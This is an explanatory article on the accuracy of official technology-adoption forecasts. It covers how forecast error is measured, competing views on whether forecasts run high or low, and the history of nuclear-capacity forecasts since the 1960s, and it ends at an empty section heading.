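# How accurate official forecasts of emerging technology adoption have been

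## What official forecasts are and how their errors are measured

An official forecast of technology adoption is a dated, numerical statement about how widely people will use a technology in some future year. It comes from a public body, or from a consultancy that public bodies hire or whose figures they commonly use. An example is "Two million homes will have a heat pump in 2030." A statement such as "Heat pumps have a bright future" does not count, because no outcome could show it to be wrong.

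Several agencies routinely publish such forecasts. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, issues an Annual Energy Outlook that runs decades ahead, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a similar outlook for the whole world. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, forecasts airline traffic, pilots, drones and its own workload for what it calls its "budget and planning needs". Australia's electricity market operator, AEMO, must estimate how many households will buy electric cars, rooftop panels and batteries. Fletcher notes in *2025 Forecast Improvement Plan consultation submission* that AEMO uses the same uptake models for both its supply reliability outlook and its long-term grid plan. Outside forecasters such as the national science agency CSIRO also produce these estimates, and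 according to IEEFA, an energy research institute, AEMO has only recently built its own model of solar and battery uptake.

Governments use other adoption forecasts directly to plan spending. A finance ministry that pays a fixed grant for each electric car has to estimate how many buyers will claim it, and a government that contracts for a rural broadband network has to estimate how many homes will subscribe.

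It is less clear how much forecasts affect decisions in practice. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) reports interviews with staff at eleven US federal offices, from the CIA's science directorate to the National Institutes of Health. The study was done for IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. What an office needed depended on how far ahead it looked. Offices that looked up to five years ahead, such as the Commerce Department bureau that decides on export controls, had to react to technologies almost ready for sale. Research funders looked five to twenty years ahead to decide which work to fund. Only the EIA looked twenty to thirty years ahead, largely for outsiders who invest in energy or write energy policy. Staff across the offices said they used forecasting mainly to stay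 aware of developments, and seldom to make a particular decision. Many would have preferred a good summary of what already existed. Staff also had no way to quantify how accurate their forecasts were, and no strong view of how accurate they should be. The interviewees were found largely by referral, so the eleven offices do not represent the whole government.

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if people decide better with it than they would have without it, even if it is inaccurate. This is partly right, since a warning may prove false because it prompted a government to act. But accuracy matters to an agency that hires staff for a forecast number of drones, or a utility that sizes a substation for a forecast number of electric cars, because an error of a factor of two costs them money. The same volume's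 definition of technology forecasting covers a machine's invention and performance as well as its "rate of diffusion". Predictions of performance are capability forecasts and predictions of diffusion are deployment forecasts, and an agency can get one right and the other badly wrong.

### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

Agencies describe much of what they publish as scenarios or targets rather than forecasts, although all three look alike on a chart. A scenario is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, whether or not the agency expects them to hold. A target is a level of adoption that a government says it wants to reach by a given date.

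EIA (2016) described the reference case of its outlook, the middle line that most readers look at, as "not intended to be a most likely prediction of the future", and the IEA likewise states that its scenarios are not forecasts. The EIA's reference case assumes that existing laws stay the same and that tax credits expire on the dates set in the statute. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that this fixed point of comparison lets analysts see what a change in the law would do. But Congress extended the tax credits for wind and solar several times, and EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) lists the assumption that they would expire as one cause of the EIA's low figures for renewable energy.

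Readers often ignore the disclaimer. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) observe in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* that policy analysts and decision makers commonly use such projections as forecasts, with little or no discussion of uncertainty. They add that the EIA itself treats the reference case as its best estimate when it calculates its past errors.

An evaluator can score a forecast by comparing it with the outcome, but scoring a scenario fairly also requires rerunning the model with its assumptions corrected. Suppose an agency calculates that households will install 1 million solar panels if a subsidy ends, but the government keeps the subsidy and households install 3 million. Anyone who planned on 1 million was wrong by a factor of three. If the model gives 2.8 million when rerun with the subsidy in place, the policy assumption explains nearly all of the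 error. If it gives 1.2 million, the model was poor and the policy change explains little of the error.

Ministers may deliberately set a target high to push an industry along, so missing it mostly reflects how well the policy was delivered and is little evidence of anyone's skill at prediction. But it is fair to score a target as a forecast once a department puts it into its own base case or budgets on the assumption that the country will meet it.

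### The error ratio

Suppose a ministry forecasts 100 charging stations and the country ends up with 200. The forecast fell short by 100 stations, which is 100% of the forecast but only 50% of the outcome. Both percentages are correct, so critics and defenders of the ministry can each cite the one that suits them. The error ratio avoids this choice by dividing the forecast by the outcome, here 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. A ratio above 1 is an overestimate, and a ratio below 1 is an underestimate.

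Using a single kind of percentage error would not be enough, because percentage errors are asymmetric. As *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains, swapping the forecast and the outcome changes the size of the error. When the error is measured as a percentage of the outcome, underestimating a positive quantity can produce an error of at most 100%, but overestimating it can produce an error of any size.

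| Forecast | Outcome | Error as share of forecast | Error as share of outcome | Error ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100% too low | 50% too low | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 200 | 100 | 50% too high | 100% too high | 2 | +0.69 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 900% too low | 90% too low | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% too high | 900% too high | 10 | +2.30 |

The last column shows why analysts put ratios on a logarithmic scale. Forecasting half the outcome and forecasting double the outcome are equally large errors in opposite directions, but 0.5 is closer to 1 than 2 is. The two ratios therefore average 1.25, which wrongly suggests a tendency to overestimate. Their logarithms average zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. Kaack and colleagues use this measure, ln(forecast ÷ outcome), for energy prices, whose errors are lopsided in this way.

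Logarithmic errors can't be calculated when the outcome is zero, which happens with technologies that arrive late or never. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which scores predictions of how many students complete academic programmes, had zeros in 209 of 608 cases and added one to both forecast and outcome. This works well enough for small counts, but for vehicles or drones the score depends on the unit. A forecast of 10,000 vehicles against an outcome of zero scores 9.2 if vehicles are counted singly and 2.4 if they are counted in thousands. It is more honest to report such a case in words.

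Averaging forecast errors without their plus and minus signs gives the typical size of the miss but does not show whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Averaging signed errors shows that tendency, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make poor forecasts look accurate, so a full assessment needs both. *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models* (Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, 2022) tested 24 measures on a model of electricity supply in 31 European countries and recommended a set of five, including a logarithmic error and a separate error for growth.

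The growth error is worth reporting because existing installations can make a forecast of the total look more accurate than it was. Suppose a country has 1,000 turbines, and an agency forecasts that it will have 1,100, but it ends up with 1,200. The ratio of forecast to outcome is 0.92, even though the agency expected 100 new turbines and the country built 200.

### Horizon and timing

The horizon is the number of years between publication and the date forecast. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so an error figure is hard to interpret without it. FAA (2026) reports that its forecasts of airline passengers missed by 0.7% on average at one year and 9.2% at five. For commercial flights handled at airport towers, the figures were 0.8% and 13.0%. The FAA counts the year of publication as the first year, so its five-year horizon is four years by the definition above. These results are for a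 mature industry, and they exclude forecasts for the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022 because the FAA wanted to judge its method in ordinary conditions. An airport that had borrowed money based on a forecast for 2020 would still have been affected by the error.

A forecast can be right about the level and wrong about the date. If an agency expects a million electric vans in 2020 and the country reaches a million in 2024, the forecast was four years early. Where adoption grows at a steady rate g, there is a simple link between this timing error and the ratio:

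years late = ln(forecast ÷ outcome) ÷ ln(1 + g)

An overestimate by a factor of two means a delay of one year if the stock doubles every year, but about fourteen years if it grows by 5% a year. A planner buying equipment with a thirty-year life may be little affected by a one-year delay but lose a great deal from a fourteen-year one. If adoption stalls below the forecast level, the delay is indefinite and the error can be measured only as a ratio.

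### Ranges and simple benchmarks

Forecasters often publish low and high cases around the base case. If they state the probability that the outcome will fall within this range, readers can check it across many forecasts. About eight in ten ranges with a stated probability of 80% should contain the outcome. If far fewer do, the forecasters were overconfident, and if nearly all do, the ranges were wider than necessary.

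Australian rules require the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) to publish checks of its forecasts' accuracy, as AEMO's *Forecasting Accuracy Reporting* explains. AEMO forecasts one level of peak demand that it expects the outcome to exceed with 90% probability and another with 10% probability, so the outcome should fall between them 80% of the time. AEMO's *Forecast Accuracy Report* (2024) records that, of five regions, New South Wales had a winter peak just below this range and Victoria had one above it. If the regions were independent, two or more of the five would fall outside their ranges about a quarter of the time by chance alone. Judging a range therefore takes many outcomes, and there are seldom many for a new technology.

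Other ranges come without probabilities. In FAA's *Alternative Forecast Scenarios* (2026), the low and high cases for airlines start from pessimistic and optimistic economic outlooks, so the gap between the cases depends on how far apart those outlooks are. The EIA's alternative cases show what happens when one assumption changes. Kaack and colleagues tested how well such cases would work as likely bounds. Across 18 energy quantities in outlooks from 2003 to 2014, only 14% of outcomes fell between the lowest and highest cases.

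A small error does not prove skill, because some quantities barely change. The usual check is to compare the forecast with a simple benchmark, such as "no change" or "the past growth rate continues". A forecast adds information only if it beats the benchmark. In the same test, "no change" was more accurate than the EIA's reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities. The period suited this benchmark because some quantities, such as electricity sales, had stopped growing.

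For a technology in rapid growth, a forecast of "no change" is far too easy to beat, and continued growth is a harder benchmark. Suppose a country has 10,000, 20,000 and then 40,000 drones in successive years, an agency forecasts 60,000 for the next year, and the actual number is 76,000. The agency's ratio of forecast to outcome is 0.79. Doubling the last figure would have given a forecast of 80,000 and a ratio of 1.05, which is closer to 1.

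Kaack and colleagues also tested whether a forecaster's past errors could be used to correct its new forecasts. For most quantities, shifting the reference case by its typical past error made it less accurate. The size of past errors was more useful than their direction. A bell curve centered on the reference case, with its width based on past errors, described the uncertainty much better than the published scenarios did. The finding rests on a short record of about thirty editions of one agency's outlook, and it may not apply to technologies that people have barely begun to adopt.

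### What the numbers count

Measuring a forecast's error requires the forecast and the outcome to count the same thing, and often they don't. For example, one may count annual sales and the other the stock in use. Take a country with 10 million cars where people buy 600,000 new ones a year. In the first year that half of those are electric, they add 300,000 electric cars, or 3% of the cars on the road. A forecast that "half of cars will be electric" is then exactly right if it meant new cars, but about seventeen times too high if it meant all cars on the road. Sales also respond within months to a subsidy or a recession, while the stock changes slowly, so sales forecasts tend to look worse even when the forecaster is just as good.

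Registration counts can also mislead, because people seldom remove devices from some registers when they stop using them. Comparing a forecast of devices in use with a count of all devices ever registered can make an overestimate look accurate.

Agencies also change definitions after making a forecast, as the FAA did when it redefined its recreational drone fleet to include only aircraft in active use. The EIA has revised how it converts renewable electricity into units of heat, which leaves gaps in some series between the recorded history and the start of an old projection. A fair comparison uses the definition in force when the forecast came out. If nobody continued the old series, an analyst has to convert one count into the other, which may add an error as large as the forecast error being measured.

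### Which forecasts people remember

The EIA's 2026 retrospective shows that US nuclear generation and electricity prices stayed fairly close to the agency's projections, while wind and solar brought surprises. The surprises are much better known because people remember forecasts that failed spectacularly.

Judging forecasts only by extreme outcomes can make good forecasters look bad, and can even make a worse forecaster look better than a good one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly foreseeable and partly noise. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. A second had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast, even though outcomes typically differed from their average by only about 1. Over all the cases, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the second's was 2.51. When only the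 highest 5% of outcomes were counted, which is roughly how newspapers select cases after a crash or a boom, the first forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the second's was 1.16.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the effect using supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, because no sales forecast can be negative. Items that sold unusually well were mostly under-forecast. Both would be true even if the forecasts were as good as possible. Similarly, someone who studies solar power because it boomed will tend to find underestimates, and someone who studies self-driving cars because they were slow to arrive will tend to find overestimates. These errors are real, but some of the pattern comes from choosing cases by their outcomes.

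Tichy's remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster predicted and then look at the outcomes. For technology, that means collecting every forecast of, say, tenfold growth within a decade, including forgotten ones, and calculating the average growth that followed. But even with a complete archive, error can't be measured where an agency published no number. The EIA, for example, wrote in 2016 that it does not try to identify disruptive technologies or when they will spread.

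## Four views of how reliable the forecasts have been

Some people who study missed forecasts think official numbers are usually too high, because sponsors want large numbers and planners forget about delays. Others think the numbers are too low for any product that gets cheaper as factories make more of it. Still others think the errors are large but not consistently in either direction. Many of the agencies and modellers who produce the numbers object that critics are scoring calculations that nobody offered as forecasts.

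### Forecasts run high

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects at the University of Oxford, focuses on the incentives of project sponsors. Cities compete with each other for money to build rail lines, and a city has a better chance if its estimate shows a low cost and many passengers. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) summarizes this as a formula in which underestimated costs plus overestimated benefits equals funding. He quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation, by which he means deliberate deception. A passenger forecast is a kind of adoption forecast, so the argument extends to any technology whose sponsors need many future users to justify public money.

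Optimism bias produces the same error without deceit, because planners sincerely expect things to go well. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo favoured this explanation. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, objected that forecasters of transport projects had made errors of the same size for 70 years, whereas honest optimists would have learned from them. Kahneman and Lovallo answered that nobody should assume experts learn from their own or other people's mistakes. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both causes operate. They expected optimism to dominate when little is at stake, and misrepresentation when a minister must have a certain project.

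Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) presents as a way to bypass both kinds of bias. The planner sets aside the details of the new project and looks up how similar projects turned out. If past rail lines typically carried half the passengers forecast, the planner halves the new forecast. This works only if past errors lean consistently one way, and Flyvbjerg argues in the same paper that they do: "the problem is bias and not inaccuracy as such".

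Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company sold tens of millions of household cleaning robots, argues that people forecast adoption far too early when they expect it to keep pace with technical improvements. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. After that, improvements may arrive every six months or so, but mass adoption takes another twenty years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. A technology needs over fifty years of wide use to reshape an economy. Outside events add to the delay. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) gives the example of the rocket company Blue Origin, which paused its tourist flights for two years to concentrate on reaching the Moon.

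Brooks has also scored his own dated predictions every year since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found them "a little too optimistic" overall, although he believes many readers had thought them very pessimistic. But in most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and such a prediction stays correct even if the thing never happens. The scorecard is therefore good at catching events that came sooner than he expected, but poor at measuring how late the others are. He also records that he did not foresee how fast total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow, from 46 when he made his predictions to 582 eight years later.

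Flyvbjerg's data come from construction and other projects, and Brooks argues mostly with company executives and the press, so neither man's evidence is mainly about official forecasts of adoption. The incentive argument also applies poorly to a statistical agency that gains nothing from a high forecast.

### Forecasts run low when production cuts costs

The best-known evidence for underestimation is a graph by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, that compares the actual growth of solar power with the forecasts in successive editions of the IEA's outlook. Actual installations rise more and more steeply, while each forecast starts from the latest real figure and then stays nearly flat. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) quotes Hoekstra's complaint that the outlook had always "assumed the sector would hardly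 grow or even contract".

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey explains why a flat line is odd. Each time the world's cumulative production of solar panels doubles, the cost per panel falls by 20–25%, according to Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. The general rule, Wright's law, says that if each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction L, then:

new cost = old cost × (1 − L)^(number of doublings)

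Suppose the world has 400 GW of solar panels and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years. The total reaches 2,400 GW, or about 2.6 doublings, so the cost falls by 44% if L is 20% and by 52% if L is 25%. A forecaster who expects flat sales has to explain why nobody would buy more panels at about half the price. Koomey also points out that the scenario in Hoekstra's graph assumed governments would renew their support policies as they expired. If those policies had caused the past growth, it is hard to see why growth should stop while they stayed in place.

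Holders of this view mostly blame the models. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model caps the share of wind and solar power, and he recalls finding three layers of such caps in the EIA's model in the 1990s, which held wind back even under high carbon taxes. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland write in pv magazine that the IEA's model appears to leave out household batteries and electric cars that feed power back to the grid, both of which would help a power system absorb more solar power. They also found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, so the fault they describe is specific to fast-growing renewables. Their group's own numbers, which include about four times as much solar capacity as the highest IEA scenario they examined, are untested.

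The alternative is to start from a technology's measured rate of improvement, as the complexity scientist Doyne Farmer and his co-authors do in work that includes *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). In *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021), Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen repeat a recommendation that modellers use Wright's law to reduce the bias in experts' guesses about future costs.

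The argument covers only some technologies. Factories make solar panels by the million, so production can double many times, but a builder of large reactors may complete only a few. Cheaper units also don't guarantee buyers. Every market fills up eventually, so an institution that assumes growth will flatten is mistaken only about when.

### Errors are large but lean neither way

If forecasts run too high for some technologies and too low for others, a planner may not know which way to correct the forecast for a new one. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*. They point out that biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture featured prominently in modelled futures, although the models only partly represented the obstacles to building them. Solar panels and batteries, by contrast, repeatedly beat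 expectations. Elder and colleagues do not think modellers could have foreseen these outcomes. Göke and colleagues add that when a technology departs from its projection, forecasters often can't tell at the time whether the change is temporary or lasting.

Probability also gives a reason to distrust a single central projection. Suppose a projection depends on several independent assumptions, each equally likely to turn out low, central or high. The chance that all of them take their central value is one in 243 with five assumptions and one in 59,049 with ten. Elder and colleagues also calculate that with 15 assumptions that follow a bell curve, there is about an even chance that at least one will land more than two standard deviations from its average. They concede that real uncertainties often move together or barely affect the result, which weakens the argument. The argument supports only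 the use of wide ranges. High and low surprises are equally likely by assumption, so it can't be evidence that real errors balance out.

Kaack and colleagues provide better support, finding that the size of the EIA's past errors was a more useful guide than their direction. For example, suppose a ministry forecasts 1 million home batteries. If nearly all similar forecasts had been double the outcome, it should plan for 500,000. If half had been double the outcome and the rest only half of it, the ministry should keep its forecast and prepare for anything from 500,000 to 2 million.

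Critics attack the IEA from both sides. Hoekstra accuses it of ignoring the growth of solar power, while NCEA's *The return of realism in global oil forecasts* complains that the agency's recent scenarios relied on "aspirations or promises" about the move away from oil. These complaints concern different fuels and different scenarios, so both could be correct, and they don't show that the IEA's errors lack a consistent direction.

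### Many of the numbers were never forecasts

The IEA answers its critics by saying that its outlook compares the effects of different choices. In *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (IEA, 2025), Tim Gould, the agency's chief energy economist, shows how much the results depend on each scenario's rules. Japan requires new cars to use about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km by 2030. The Current Policies Scenario leaves that standard unchanged after 2030, while the Stated Policies Scenario assumes that Japan keeps tightening it, so new cars use about 3 litres in 2050. The Current Policies Scenario also assumes slow progress against obstacles such as weak grids, so it tends to show new technologies spreading more slowly than they recently have. Someone who scores that scenario as a forecast is partly scoring an assumption that the agency announced in advance. This defence applies less well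 to Hoekstra's graph, because the scenario he used assumed that governments would renew their policies.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body for nuclear energy, also publishes a low and a high case for nuclear power instead of one expected figure.

Elder and colleagues go further and argue that long-range energy models should not be used to predict at all. They use an invented example to distinguish four kinds of claim. Saying that onshore wind capacity is 20–50% higher in a model where the government reduces investors' risk describes the model. "This policy would increase wind capacity by 20–50%" is a prediction about the world, and "governments should adopt this policy" is a prescription. The diagnostic claim is that lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. A banker can check this without using the model, and it may be true even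 if the 20–50% estimate is badly wrong.

To reach such a claim, modellers first vary their assumptions to find where a result stops holding, then ask what in the real world could produce that result. Elder and colleagues cite a study in which a model's results favoured nuclear plants that store heat, because these plants could store energy at midday, when solar power was cheap, and release it through a larger turbine when demand was high, which saved money on batteries. The modellers should then try to refute their own explanation by looking for a bug, trying other reasonable inputs and representing the system differently. Finally, they should explain the mechanism and its limits in plain language.

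Elder and colleagues are proposing how modellers should work, and they know of no study, including their own, that does everything they propose. They also consider predictions from these models "inherently unreliable". Their argument is therefore a weak defence of an agency whose year-by-year gigawatt figures have already guided investment.

Göke and colleagues offer a different defence: scenarios help governments and companies to coordinate, and credibility matters more than accuracy for this purpose. In the 1970s France expanded nuclear power to meet a predicted rise in electricity demand. The reasoning behind the prediction was wrong, but the state power company promoted electric heating, and demand rose anyway. Similarly, higher solar projections might have attracted more investment and led to more solar power. But Göke and colleagues accept that the IEA's disclaimers do not stop decision-makers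 from treating the scenarios as predictions. Even specialist journalists sometimes do this. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, carefully defines each scenario in the 2026 outlook, yet also reports that renewables "are set to become" the largest energy source in the early 2040s.

### What would settle the disagreements

Flyvbjerg and Hoekstra could both be right about the direction of error, since metro lines and solar panels have little in common. To test this fairly, researchers would sort a complete archive of forecasts by features visible at the time, such as whether the technology is built on site or in a factory, and whether the forecaster had a stake in it. Correcting a group's forecasts is worthwhile if their average logarithmic error stays clearly above or below zero in new forecasts as well as old ones. Otherwise, it is better to give wide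 ranges. Successive editions of one outlook shouldn't count as separate evidence, because they may all repeat the same mistake about one boom.

**The cause of error.** Researchers could compare forecasts of the same technology, made in the same year, by its sponsors and by people with nothing to gain. Deception should make the sponsors' forecasts higher than the others, while shared optimism should raise both. If a model's built-in caps caused the error, rerunning the model without them should remove most of it. An error's persistence proves little about its cause. The IEA repeated its solar error for years, yet according to Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart*, Hoekstra did not attribute it to political manipulation by the energy industry. Confessions would be stronger evidence of deception, but *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) identifies only two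 studies that got forecasters and managers to talk about misrepresentation.

Pielke's *Hits and Misses* takes a middle position on whether scenarios can be scored for accuracy. It argues that they are not forecasts but must be plausible to be useful. Researchers could rerun old models with the policies that governments actually adopted, and could also compare an agency's scenarios with its explicit forecasts. The IEA publishes both, and Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the IEA raised its forecast of renewable additions in 2021 by nearly 40% within a year. The IEA had earlier expected the pandemic to do more damage, so this one revision is weak evidence of a persistent bias. If explicit forecasts missed in the same direction as scenarios over many years, the difference between the two would explain little of the scenarios' error.

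Whether the record carries over to AI depends partly on which past technologies AI resembles. Data centres are large construction projects like those Flyvbjerg studies, while the falling cost of computation looks more like solar power. When a reader suggested to Brooks that generative AI might shorten the usual cycles, he replied that people had made the "this time is different" mistake in all his earlier examples. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that AI will spread at the speed of older software. Fusion planners have a similar problem because there are no existing fusion plants to compare with. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they borrow cost records from nuclear fission, space missions and large scientific facilities, although nobody knows how well those records transfer. For AI, the most direct evidence comes from dated forecasts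 that have already come due, with predictions of capability scored separately from predictions of use. Forecasts about a group of older technologies should be given weight if correcting AI forecasts for the errors in them brings the AI forecasts closer to the outcomes.

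## Nuclear power forecasts since the 1960s

Official forecasts of nuclear power go back more than sixty years, so the target dates of many have passed. The forecasts were far too high until about 1980, somewhat too low in the 1990s, and too high again from about 2005.

Most nuclear forecasts give installed capacity in gigawatts, and one large reactor supplies about 1 GW. Gross capacity is the nameplate figure, while net capacity excludes the power the plant itself uses. World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, a page from the industry's trade body, puts the gross figure about 5% higher. That difference is trivial compared with the forecast errors of the 1970s, but it is a fair fraction of some later errors.

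### The boom forecasts

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, a 1975 IAEA article by Goodman and Krymm, lists successive forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980. The nearest available figure for actual capacity is 49.7 GW on 1 January 1979, from *Nuclear Power Development* by Krymm and Charpentier. Any reactors that opened in the following months would slightly lower the ratios of forecast to actual capacity.

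| Forecast made in | US capacity forecast for 1980 (GW) | Years ahead | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 1966 | 95 | 14 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 145 | 13 | 2.9 |
| 1970 | 150 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1971 | 151 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 1972 | 132 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 1974 | 102 | 6 | 2.1 |

Unusually, the most accurate of the eight forecasts was made 18 years ahead, and it was slightly too low. The forecast made six years ahead was still double the outcome, although builders must already have started on most of the reactors due by 1980.

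Reactor orders probably explain much of the rise. American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's 1994 EIA article, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. A forecast based on these orders would have been high. But utilities later cancelled many of the orders, and by 1994 they had completed none of the reactors ordered after 1973.

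The errors were much larger for the year 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett quote a 1972 forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then developed both civilian nuclear power and weapons, of 825 to 1,500 GW of American capacity in 2000. Actual capacity was 98 GW, so the error ratios are 8.4 and 15. The AEC's forecast had hardly changed by December 1974, after the oil crisis, when its range was 850 to 1,400 GW. A paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes a forecast of 1,200 GW to the EIA, a ratio of 12. But the EIA opened only in 1977, and 1,200 GW lies inside both AEC ranges, so this may well be an AEC forecast under its successor's name and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

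In their reference case, Goodman and Krymm forecast 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000. The world had 361 GW in 2002, so the forecast was about ten times too high. Even the IAEA's current high case for 2050 is less than a third of what they forecast for 2000.

The world had about 92 GW of nuclear capacity in 1975. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of four, a smaller error than Goodman and Krymm's, which was too high by a factor of ten. Growth at the previous decade's rate of about 29% a year would have produced more than 50,000 GW. Goodman and Krymm had therefore assumed a severe slowdown, to about 16% a year, but growth slowed much further, to about 5%.

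By 1980 the IAEA had lowered its forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW. Krymm and Charpentier called this range "relatively modest" compared with earlier forecasts, but it was still three to four and a half times the actual capacity in 2000.

### What the forecasters assumed

Before 1973, forecasters assumed that electricity use in rich countries would keep growing by 7 to 8% a year until the end of the century, as it had for a generation. Gielecki and Hewlett put American growth at 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, but only 2.9% from 1974 to 1993. Over 25 years, demand grows about sixfold at 7.5% a year but only doubles at 2.9%, so a forecast that was right about everything else would have been about three times too high. The AEC's 1972 range was 8 to 15 times too high. On a logarithmic scale, overestimating demand accounts for roughly half of the error at the bottom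 of that range and 40% at the top.

French planners made the same mistake about demand. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, by a French group critical of the country's nuclear programme, tabulates the forecasts of PEON, the official commission whose reports guided that programme. PEON worked on the rule that electricity use doubles every ten years. Its 1964 forecasts were good at first and then drifted away from the truth as the excess growth compounded:

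| Year forecast | PEON's 1964 forecast (TWh) | Actual use (TWh) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 150 | 140 | 1.07 |
| 1975 | 205 | 181 | 1.13 |
| 1980 | 290 | 249 | 1.16 |
| 1985 | 410 | 303 | 1.35 |

PEON's 1973 report, which led to France's large nuclear building programme, forecast that the country would use 750 TWh of electricity in 2000. Actual use was about 430 TWh, so the forecast was 1.7 times the actual figure. The promotion of electric heating that Göke and colleagues describe therefore only partly fulfilled the forecast.

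PEON's last reports, in the late 1970s, projected 158 GW of French nuclear capacity by 2000, about two and a half times the 64 GW France eventually had. The American and French errors had different consequences. American utilities cancelled 138 reactors at various stages of planning and construction, while the French state power company cancelled none of its orders. Global Chance argues that France ended up with too many reactors, which discouraged energy saving and renewable power.

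Other energy forecasters also expected too much growth in demand. *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), by Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, reviewed long-term forecasts of American energy use. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' summary of the review, models from the early 1970s all greatly overestimated total energy use in 2000 because they extended trends from a period of cheap oil. The only projection that came close was by the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who was trying to show that a future powered by renewables was possible rather than extend current trends. One accurate projection among many does not prove that his method was better, but it does show that a scenario can be more accurate than a forecast.

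The second assumption was that cheap fuel would make nuclear stations more economical than oil-fired ones. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil, even if the price of uranium ore tripled and the cost of enriching it doubled. A plant running 65% of the time would then save about $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, enough to repay the largest difference they expected in building costs within three or four years. They concluded that, on cost alone, nearly every large new station built to run around the clock from 1980 should be nuclear, until nuclear plants made up about 60% of capacity.

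Besides cost, Goodman and Krymm listed licensing, public attitudes, construction delays and the difficulty of borrowing large sums at high interest rates as obstacles, and this list is a good summary of what went wrong. They also calculated a hypothetical maximum of 5,300 GW for 2000, which assumed that countries would overcome every obstacle specific to nuclear power within ten years. They could not estimate how much the obstacles would limit growth, and their reference case of 3,600 GW was only about a third below the maximum. Actual capacity in 2000 was 93% below it.

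Construction costs were the most direct source of error in the calculation. Gielecki and Hewlett report an EIA study that compared cost estimates for 75 American plants with their final costs, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest.

| Construction began | First estimate ($ per kW) | Final cost ($ per kW) | Final cost ÷ first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
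| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Plants begun in 1976 and 1977 cost about $1,500 per kilowatt more than those begun ten years earlier. Overall prices roughly doubled between 1974 and 1982, so the yearly fuel saving of $70 was worth perhaps $140 in 1982 dollars. The extra building cost would have cancelled out more than ten years of those savings. Utilities raised their estimates as they gained experience, but never by enough. Final costs were about 14% higher than even the estimates made when plants were 90% complete.

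Worldwide reactor orders fell from 52 in 1974 to 9 in 1978, partly because slower growth in demand and rising building costs had already weakened the economic case for nuclear power. Krymm and Charpentier argued in 1980 that economics could not explain the slump, so its causes must be "human and political". Opposition to nuclear power certainly contributed, and stricter safety rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 made plants more expensive. The AEC and the IAEA also had an institutional interest in a large nuclear industry, but the errors about demand made by PEON and the other models show that a forecaster could be badly wrong without one.

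### The forecasts of decline

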